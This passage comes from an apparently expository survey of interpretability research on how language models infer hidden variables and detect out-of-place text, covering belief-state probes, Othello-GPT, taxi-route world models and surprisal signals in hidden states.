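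If a model learns to infer a text's source because this helps it predict the text, then giving it the source during training should weaken that skill. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. They trained some models with labels for these choices in front of half the texts, and others with no labels. They then gave all the models unlabeled text and trained simple classifiers to recover the labels from the models' hidden states.

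After five tokens, the classifiers did little better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, and clearly better on models trained with none. This difference affected what the models wrote. Given the first five tokens of a string, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and the model trained with all five labels never did. Given 50 tokens, both did so about 83% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for the latent-variable account, because the researchers changed the models' need to infer the source, and the models' ability to infer it changed too.

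### Belief states in a small transformer

The Bayesian account concerns what a good predictor should compute. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the computation inside a network. (The residual stream is the running hidden state that each layer adds to.)

They generated training text from a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a visible token at each step. This one had three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then produces a token. Each state has a different most likely token, which it produces with probability 0.85, and it produces each of the other two with probability 0.075.

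An ideal reader who knows the recipe still can't see the state, but can keep a probability for each one and update it after every letter. This set of probabilities is a *belief state*. Working through the recipe gives these values:

| Letters so far | State 1 (favours A) | State 2 (favours B) | State 3 (favours C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
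| A B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the letters alone. They used linear regression to predict the ideal reader's three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the network's final hidden state. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually over training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the ideal reader's probabilities among the sequences, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not produce the fractal unless each hidden state was paired with the right probabilities.

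The researchers used a second process to check whether the network was only storing its next-token forecast. The process repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. At the start of a cycle and after its first bit, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the forecasts are identical, but a reader who confuses the two positions will later mispredict the third bit. The arrangement of the hidden states matched the arrangement of the ideal belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the arrangement of next-token forecasts much less well (0.31). For this process, no single layer was enough, so the researchers combined the hidden states from all the layers.

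So a network trained on next-token prediction can keep information that doesn't affect the next token if that information will matter later. The same could apply to the pizza sentence. Knowing whether someone inserted it may barely help the model predict the next token if that token is a line break, but it helps a great deal in predicting the sentence after that.

### From toy processes to ordinary text

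Natural language has far more hidden states than three. Shai and colleagues point out that a full set of probabilities over them wouldn't fit in a real model's activations, so the model would have to compress it. It might track topic, author and mood separately instead of keeping a probability for every combination. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on text from five independent hidden processes, scrambled together so that no token revealed its parts. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, but the networks settled on about 10, the number needed to track the processes separately. Early in training, they tracked processes separately even when the processes weren't fully independent and doing so made their predictions worse.

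*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested the idea on text closer to English. Google's Gemma-2-2B model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea added one of eight fixed patterns to its hidden states, a technique called *steering*. The patterns were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active pattern switched to a neighbouring one. The resulting text looked like ordinary, slightly odd prose. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents and used regression to recover the active pattern from the new model's hidden states. This picked the right pattern 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal reader with full access to Gemma and 12.5% for guessing. Another model, trained on documents where the patterns changed in no particular order, reached 52%. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the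 patterns, and a smaller part from learning which pattern tends to follow which.

Models trained on real text also adjust when a source changes. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of 1,000 random numbers with an average of 300, then switched without warning to numbers with an average of 700. The centre of the model's forecast moved quickly to the new average. The spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, and the hidden states followed a matching path. A wider forecast makes sense when the old explanation has failed and the new one is still uncertain.

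A story's mood is a hidden fact that is harder to define. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate the story's happiness, sadness and four other emotions from 0 to 10. In one story, happiness dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. A linear formula could predict these ratings from hidden states computed before the model saw any question about emotions. Steering the model towards happiness shifted the ratings. These results suggest that the model tracks a story's mood without being asked, though they don't show that its ratings are right.

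It's less clear whether large models store these estimates in the geometric form that Shai and colleagues found. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that form a triangle or a similar shape and found 13 candidates, some of which seemed to concern formality or grammatical person. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, while none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only the candidate for grammatical person also gave convincing results under steering. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

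### What the loss doesn't teach

Training reinforces an estimate only to the extent that it lowers the loss on the training text. In the pizza example, considering insertion saved about 2 nats in one of every 1,000 sentences. At 25 tokens per sentence, that averages 0.00008 nats per token, so a model might well learn thousands of more useful things first. But at the same invented rate, 15 trillion tokens of training text would contain 600 million such sentences, which gives the model many examples to learn from.

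A simpler method may also achieve most of the improvement in prediction. A network could predict that an essay will return to startups by favouring words that were frequent in the last few pages, without estimating whether anyone had inserted anything. The base models that preferred "discovered by the medication" to "discovered by the guest" seem to have relied on a similar shortcut.

The loss also never measures the probability of the text already read, as Vaishnavh Nagarajan's blog post *What does a language model model?* discusses. Adding the same amount to all of a model's raw scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the loss doesn't fix the scores' overall level. Nagarajan suspects that the level still tends to be high after familiar text and low after bizarre text, as a side effect of how training adjusts the network. That would explain why a recent method can use raw scores to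 detect some false statements in a model's output. Whether the pattern has a mathematical explanation is an open question.

Training may fail to produce an ability even when good prediction requires it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a puzzle. The prompt lists the links in a small network where several paths lead out from a central point, and names a goal at the end of one path. The answer is the sequence of points from the centre to the goal. The puzzle is easy to solve by tracing the path backwards from the goal, since there is only one way to go.

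Models trained on 200,000 of these puzzles chose the first step no better than chance. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time. The cause is *teacher forcing*, the practice of basing each prediction in training on the real text so far. Once a model can see the first step of the correct answer, it can find each later step by looking up the next link. It learns this trick quickly, and after that it can learn to look ahead only from the first step, which isn't enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick a "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. When they supplied a wrong first step, most models followed that path to its end almost every time. When they reversed the answers so that the goal came first, even small models trained from scratch could learn the task.

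In the path puzzle, the model never learns the right first step, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't help. This is different from the problem of small errors accumulating. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but a program that checks the model's output could catch some of those errors.

Detecting a foreign sentence is easier in one respect, because the model sees the evidence before it needs it. But teacher forcing may still weaken the training signal, because once a few words of the resumed essay are visible, they reveal the subject, and the model can predict the rest without having identified the interruption. Noticing the pizza sentence therefore improves prediction mostly within that sentence and in the first few tokens after it.

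## What it means for a model to represent something, and how this is tested

A network that infers a sentence's source can make much the same predictions as one that relies on a shortcut. To tell them apart, researchers examine the hidden states, as Shai and colleagues did when they recovered an ideal reader's beliefs from a small transformer. Researchers often describe such a finding by saying that the network *represents* something. People in machine learning also use that word for any hidden state, which makes the claim trivially true, but philosophers of cognitive science use it more strictly.

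### Three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, pairs each of three conditions for representation that philosophers widely accept with an experiment. The table applies them to the claim that a model represents a sentence as out of place.

| Condition | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Hidden states differ between sentences that fit and sentences that don't | Predict which is which from the hidden states |
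| Use | The model's output depends on this difference | Erase the difference and see if the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | A hidden state can be wrong about a sentence | Correct a mistaken hidden state and see if the output improves |

A claim that a model uses some information can be tested by erasing that information. Harding requires that the edit leave other information intact, and that the output get worse in the way the claim predicts. Suppose a model given "The man with the children" predicts "is" over "are" by 99% to 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should bring the two verbs close to 50% each. If the model instead predicts "was" over "were", still by 99% to 1%, the edit has affected tense instead of number and hasn't tested the claim.

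Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its hidden states misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing those states to represent the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions close to the first two but rejects the third, because a correct representation can lead to failure and an incorrect one to success. An accurate map will reliably mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round, while a map of Toronto that is right only about the highways works for a driver who stays on them. This is a fair objection to including error in the definition, but the test is still useful. If correcting one specific piece of information repairs a mistake, that is good evidence about what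 the information was for.

### Probes and what their accuracy means

The usual test for information is a *probe*, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states. The language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe for two categories multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a probability:

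P(out of place) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights (1.5, 0.5, −1) and *b* = −1. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Adding *b* gives 1, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.73. With more than two categories, the probe has a separate set of weights for each category and applies softmax to the totals.

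A probe's loss on new examples also sets a lower bound on how much information the hidden states carry. The information that hidden states *h* carry about a property *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

which is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the hidden state minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the sentences are out of place, the initial uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with a loss of 0.20 shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.49 nats.

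A hidden state can carry information that takes a lot of computation to extract. If the hidden states only stored the words of a sentence, a powerful enough probe could learn to recognise odd sentences by itself. Its accuracy would then reflect the probe's abilities and be weak evidence about the language model.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this problem by giving the probe a second, meaningless task. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random label, so that "cat" might have label 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising the label for each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

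| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate at labeling parts of speech, but it can also learn almost any arbitrary list, so its high score is weaker evidence about the language model. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on the model's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer may have been more accurate only because it made individual words easier to identify.

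*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hidden states record which word they belong to, and this helps the probe memorise the labels. Selectivity is therefore better for spotting overly powerful probes than for measuring exactly what a model represents.

Control tasks of this kind also don't catch a probe that detects the wrong property. Suppose a researcher plants sentences about food in essays about startups. A probe could score 100% by detecting food, but it would then flag ordinary sentences in a cookbook. To rule this out, the researcher would need to plant sentences on many subjects and also put the same food sentences in recipes, where they fit. Researchers who train probes to recognise test-like text face the same problem.

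*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in AUC (where guessing scores 0.5) for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for another model, so they were detecting something besides position.

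Even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the model encodes that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found, using a synthetic task, that networks encode properties they don't need for the task. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### Steering and patching

*Steering* adds a direction *v* to a hidden state, scaled by a strength α:

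*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The direction may be a probe's weights, or the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of text. In the three-number example, subtracting the probe's weights from the hidden state gives (0.5, −1.5, 1.5), and the probe's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.08. The language model uses the direction if this edit changes what it writes, for example if it no longer calls the sentence out of place. The drop in the probe's probability isn't evidence of use, because subtracting a probe's weights always lowers that probe's output.

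*Patching* copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run "The capital of Italy is" and save the hidden state for "Italy" at layer 10. The researcher then runs "The capital of France is", replaces the layer-10 state for "France" with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied state carried information that the later layers used. Repeating this at every layer and position shows which hidden states affect the answer.

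Patching and steering can both mislead. A large enough edit will disrupt almost any computation, so researchers compare their edit with one of the same size in a random direction. Steering has the further problem that it may create a state that never occurs in normal use, whereas patching inserts a state the model itself produced. A good result is a specific change that the experimenter predicted, and such predictions are much easier to make about board games than about ordinary text.

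### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own, and every disc in that line changes colour. The legal moves therefore depend on who owns each disc, and ownership can change many times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E6", with one token per square. The network, called Othello-GPT, had eight layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state. Its training data didn't include the board, the rules or any indication that C4 is next to B4.

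After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on a full set of games was still 0.02%. Yetman treats this as strong evidence against the view that such networks are just giant look-up tables, since a look-up table would have no entries for the games left out of training.

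Next, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with one extra layer of computation misclassified 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% on an untrained network, so the probe had not just learned the rules of Othello by itself. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer of the trained network.

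The editing experiment then tested whether the network uses the board state that the probe reads. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the network's hidden states until the probe gave that square a different colour, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The altered board had a different set of legal moves, and they counted how many of these the network missed and how many illegal moves it predicted. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

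They repeated the edits with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have copied its answers for these boards from any game. An edited hidden state also misrepresents the game that was actually played, and the network's predictions are wrong in the matching way.

#### Mine and yours

The linear probes had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels from black, white and empty to *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, where "mine" means a piece belonging to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

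The reason is that a linear probe can add but can't multiply. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if it's black's turn and −1 if it's white's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. So a linear probe for colour will fail even if the network stores both *m* and *t* plainly.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states at each layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move, so the network doesn't need to represent the discs as black and white. The linear probes had failed because the researchers had guessed the wrong categories. A probe for "out of place" could fail in the same way if a model classifies sentences by their likely author.

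*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

#### One board or many rules

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT doesn't always reconstruct the whole board before working out the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often got the full set of legal moves right at an earlier layer than all 64 squares. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict them. But the network's representation of the board still mattered then, because editing it changed the predicted moves correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors.

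The network also seems to compute the board from many narrow rules. One of its neurons becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the hidden state towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Other neurons respond to a few arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such neurons.

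The narrow rules describe how the network computes the contents of each square. Whether its hidden states carry those contents, and whether its predictions depend on them, are separate questions, which the probes and edits answer. A messy calculation can still produce the right board, so the rules are compatible with the network having a real model of the game, though some people take them to mean it has none. The rules do count against the idea that the network learned Othello in the compact form that a person would write down.

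There is also some evidence that the network's representations of the 64 squares share a structure. A linear probe for the board needs 192 directions, one for each combination of square and status. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe with one list of numbers for each square, another for each status, and a rule for combining them. It had 43% fewer parameters than the linear probe and still reached 99% accuracy. The lists for the squares also formed a surface that reflected the board's rows and columns, although nobody had given the probe that layout. However, edits based on either probe left almost no errors, so we can't tell from them which probe better describes what the network does.

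#### Illegal moves

An illegal move in Othello is an anomaly with an exact definition. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one and probed the model's hidden state at that move. A linear probe separated the legal and illegal versions, which had identical earlier moves, with an AUC of 0.94. A second probe usually identified which rule the move had broken, such as playing on an occupied square or failing to trap any discs.

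The network had trained only on legal games, so it had never seen an illegal move or a comment on one. The probe, however, had labelled examples of both legal and illegal moves, so Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs only legal games. It measures how much the hidden state changes from one move to the next and flags unusually small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.68, which is better than guessing but unreliable for any single move. Converting the hidden states into a larger set of mostly inactive features raised the AUC to about 0.75.

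These results satisfy the information condition for illegal moves but not yet the use condition. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. The network's later predictions may never use the difference that the probe found.

### Taxi routes

Othello-GPT makes few errors and represents the board accurately, but a model can make few errors without an accurate representation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The networks found valid routes between new pairs of points, usually the shortest ones. Vafa and colleagues then worked out which streets would have to exist for the networks' routes to be possible. The resulting map looked little like Manhattan.

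They also compared pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes, since the taxi is in the same place. The networks often failed this test, and they also failed when the researchers forced the taxi to take detours. Othello-GPT had a similar weakness when it was trained on championship games instead of random ones. Cao and colleagues note that this version could accept a move after one series of moves and reject it after another that led to the same board.

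All of these tests measure a network's output. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden states of three of the taxi networks and got a more complicated result. For each network, they counted the intersections they could identify from its hidden states at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Intersections identified | Rides with no illegal turn | Rides reaching the goal despite detours |
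|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The network trained on random walks had an accurate map and used it to choose its moves. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues started with a simulated taxi at one intersection. They subtracted the direction for that intersection from the network's hidden state and added the direction for another intersection, one move from the goal. The network then made the correct move for the new location 93% of the time. It never made that move without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections instead.

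This network made illegal turns because it sometimes confused one intersection with another. It has to distinguish 4,516 intersections, but most of the variation between the directions that represent them lies in 244 dimensions, so many of those directions overlap. On long rides far from the goal, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens. Another intersection's signal can then become the strongest, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

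Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the direction for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, since correcting the network's information about its location fixed many of its mistakes. It also shows that an inaccurate map drawn from a network's output doesn't prove that the network's internal map is inaccurate.

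The original conclusion still seems right for the other two networks. The network trained on noisy shortest routes had the same size and next-token objective as the one trained on random walks, yet its hidden states identified far fewer intersections. Random walks reach each intersection from many directions and leave it by many streets, while shortest routes repeat the same efficient paths. So whether next-token prediction produces an accurate map depends heavily on the training text.

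### Orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what assumptions guide a network's generalisation. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the gravitational force on each planet, to see how it extrapolated. This second task should have been easy if the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. The transformer predicted orbits well, but the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law.

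They applied the same method to Othello and found that networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Treating them alike makes sense for a next-token predictor, but it loses information that may matter later. Beckmann and colleagues saw a milder version in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions but the network could still tell them apart. The similarity helped, because if the network confused two such intersections, its next turn would usually still be legal.

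The wrong law of gravity may have an equally ordinary explanation. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration *a* from its current position, so two recent positions are enough to predict the next one:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*) Δ*t*²

A network can predict a planet's path well without calculating a force. If it is given hundreds of earlier positions, it can fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did decades before Newton, and continue along the curve. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) varied how many past positions a transformer was given. The transformer fitted ellipses when it had a long history and computed forces when it had a very short one.

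## How surprise at a word shows up inside the network

When a model processes "is" in "The capital of France is banana", it assigns most of the probability for the next word to "Paris". At the position of "banana", attention can draw on the hidden states at "is" that produced this prediction. The network therefore has access to both the predicted word and the actual one, and can in principle compare them.

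When the network processes "banana", it has only partial access to the prediction it made at "is". Attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below, so layer 10 at "banana" can use the layer-9 state for "is" but not the later states, where the prediction is closer to its final form. No layer can use the final state, which determines the probabilities, so the network has to estimate the surprisal of "banana" from an unfinished prediction.

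Attention also provides a simple way to compare the forecast with the token that appears. It weights each earlier token using a score computed from two lists of numbers, a *query* from the current token and a *key* from the earlier one, which are multiplied entry by entry and summed. Suppose the key at "is" encodes the forecast "Paris" as (2, 0, 1). If the query for "Paris" is also (2, 0, 1), the score is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. If the query for "banana" is (0, 3, 0), the score is 0. A low score would then indicate that the forecast had failed.

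Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that "concordance heads", a type of attention unit, make this kind of comparison when a model checks whether its output matches what it was about to write. This is speculative, and a network could also estimate how well a word fits without using its earlier prediction. Training would favour some estimate of surprise because a model that keeps encountering unexpected tokens should become less certain about the next one, as Llama-3.2-1B did when the average of a list of numbers suddenly changed.

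### Distance from ordinary text

Early work looked for anomalies in hidden states without using the model's predictions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, studied BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. They ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through each model and fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the hidden states at each layer. They measured how far the hidden states of new sentences lay from the centre.

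The measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

d = √((*y* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*y* − μ))

where *y* is the new hidden state, μ is the average state, and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose a state has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A state that is 5 above average on the first number is at a distance of 5, while one that is 5 above average on the second is at a distance of only 0.5. The anomaly score for a token is half the squared distance plus a constant, and the score for a sentence is the sum over its tokens.

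A Gaussian fitted to RoBERTa's hidden states gave the unacceptable sentence the higher anomaly score in 83.0% of BLiMP's minimal pairs. GPT-2 had reached 80.1% using sentence probability. The Gaussian was fitted without examples of errors, so the errors must have moved the hidden states away from their usual range. In the lower layers, however, the score mostly measured how rare a word was, an effect that faded in the higher layers.

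Li and colleagues then compared three types of anomaly, using sentences from BLiMP and seven psycholinguistic studies. The table gives one example of each type. Its last two columns compare RoBERTa's anomaly score with a more direct test, in which the researchers hid the critical word and checked whether RoBERTa gave the correct word a higher probability than the anomalous one.

| Type | Anomalous sentence | Where the type generally stood out | Accuracy from hidden states | Accuracy from word probability |
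|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | "The cats won't eating the food…" | From layers 3–4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Semantic | "The cats won't bake the food…" | From about layer 9 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Commonsense | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" | No layer | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The order is only a tendency. Sentences like "The pilot amazed the airplane" are semantic anomalies, but they stood out as early as the grammatical ones. In BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical anomalies stood out.

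In the bottom row, RoBERTa's probabilities nearly always favoured "defendants" over "sheriffs", so the model had the relevant knowledge, but the anomaly score was no better than chance. One reason may be that the Mahalanobis distance combines deviations in every direction. If hidden states with 768 numbers followed a Gaussian exactly, the squared distance of an ordinary word would average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A shift of three standard deviations along a single direction would add only 9 to the squared distance. A probe measuring the right direction would easily detect that shift, while the distance would barely change. Comparing two versions of the same sentence removes some of the background variation, but probably not all.

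BERT and RoBERTa are also limited as evidence about failed predictions, because they learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Their hidden state for a word therefore already reflects what comes after it, unlike in a model such as Opus, which reads from left to right.

### Plausibility and grammar in newer models

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested Phi-2, a left-to-right model, on 1,520 short sentences, half of which ended in an impossible word ("The baker near the school bakes sunlight"). A classifier could tell the two kinds of sentence apart only in layers 18 to 30 of 32, with a peak AUC of 0.72 at layer 22. The paper compares this result with the N400, an electrical response in the human brain about 400 milliseconds after a word that makes no sense.

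The comparison seems premature, because the classifier received only one number per layer, the average of all the activations in the sentence. It is surprising that the classifier works at all, but we can conclude little from a failure in the lower layers, since averaging would erase most of what those layers contain.

Directions found from labelled examples are more sensitive. The directions that Lepori and colleagues used to separate impossible events from unlikely ones also show the order in which distinctions emerge across layers. Inconceivable events, such as baking a cake inside a sigh, separate from the rest first. Probable events then separate from impossible ones, next from improbable ones, and finally improbable events separate from impossible ones. The same order appears during training and as models get larger. So hidden states do carry information about commonsense plausibility,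 though this finding comes from different models and a different method than the null result for RoBERTa.

Lepori and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma-2-2B's likely continuations included "spoon" and "bottle of milk". After the researchers added the direction for impossible events, the likely continuations included "new song", "video game" and "snake". Across 30 sentence openings, steering towards improbable, impossible and inconceivable events produced continuations that were increasingly surprising to the original model, as expected. Steering didn't always work. When steered towards inconceivable events, Llama-3.2-3B still produced continuations in which people hit a ball with a bat. The researchers compared steering only with no steering, so some of the added surprise may come from disturbing the network in any way, rather than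 from the specific directions they added.

For grammatical errors, the signal appears at the word where the error occurs. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, examined 25 base models on pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They subtracted the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and used the resulting direction as a probe. The probe showed no difference at the token before the error, as expected, and a difference at the error itself in every model.

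The probes could still have been detecting improbable text rather than ungrammatical text. To check, the researchers built new probes from the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical sentences and the least probable fifth of the grammatical ones. A probe that had learned only to detect improbable text would now get its answers backwards. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

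Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with crude artificial errors. They took 50,000 sentences, made a corrupted copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the copies from the originals. The probe was better than sentence probability at judging grammar on three English test sets, but worse at judging plausibility. It also worked in languages it hadn't been trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUC on Swedish sentences was 0.83, against 0.66 for probability.

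These signs of surprise don't show that a network contains a dedicated error detector. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) searched six models for one. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a larger set of mostly inactive features, and picked out the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences. Switching off a true error detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, switching off the features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but also raised that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena passed all their tests, and only in GPT-2.

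Sparse autoencoders can miss features, as Hardy and Padó acknowledge, and a difference spread over many features could still form a clear direction for a probe. Wang and colleagues' probes worked fairly well even on small random subsets of a model's neurons, which suggests the signal is widely spread.

### Directions that track surprise

In May 2026, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey looked for a representation of surprise inside Llama-3.1-70B, in both its base and instruction-tuned versions. They ran text through the models, recorded each token's surprisal and the hidden states at its position, then sorted the states into bins by surprisal and averaged each bin. The averages formed a curve ordered from the least surprising tokens to the most surprising. So after the network reads a token, its hidden states carry information about how low a probability it had assigned to that token.

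They then tested how a surprising token affects the model's next prediction. They fixed a piece of text, computed the model's entropy H for the next token, added one token, and measured the entropy again. The added token ranged from the model's top-ranked token to an unlikely alternative. Because the earlier text stayed the same, any difference between trials had to come from the added token. They did this for 20 chat prompts and 50 passages of web text with the instruction-tuned model, and for 50 passages with the base model.

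The results roughly fitted a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ *a* × (S − H) / H + β

where S is the surprisal of the added token and ΔH is the change in entropy. Multiplying by H gives

ΔH ≈ *a*E + βH

where E is the excess surprisal. A token that is more surprising than the model expected makes the next forecast less certain, and *a* measures how strongly. The value of *a* was similar in all three conditions. The value of β was close to zero for web text in both models, but strongly negative in chat.

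To illustrate the pattern with invented values, suppose the entropy is 2 nats, *a* is 0.1, and β is 0 for web text and −0.4 in chat.

| Added token | New entropy, web text | New entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|
| As surprising as expected (E = 0) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 nats more surprising (E = 3) | 2.3 | 1.5 |

In chat, then, the model's predictions become more certain even when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. However, the chat measurements all came from the start of a reply. An opening word may determine much of what follows, so part of the difference in β could be due to position rather than the chat format.

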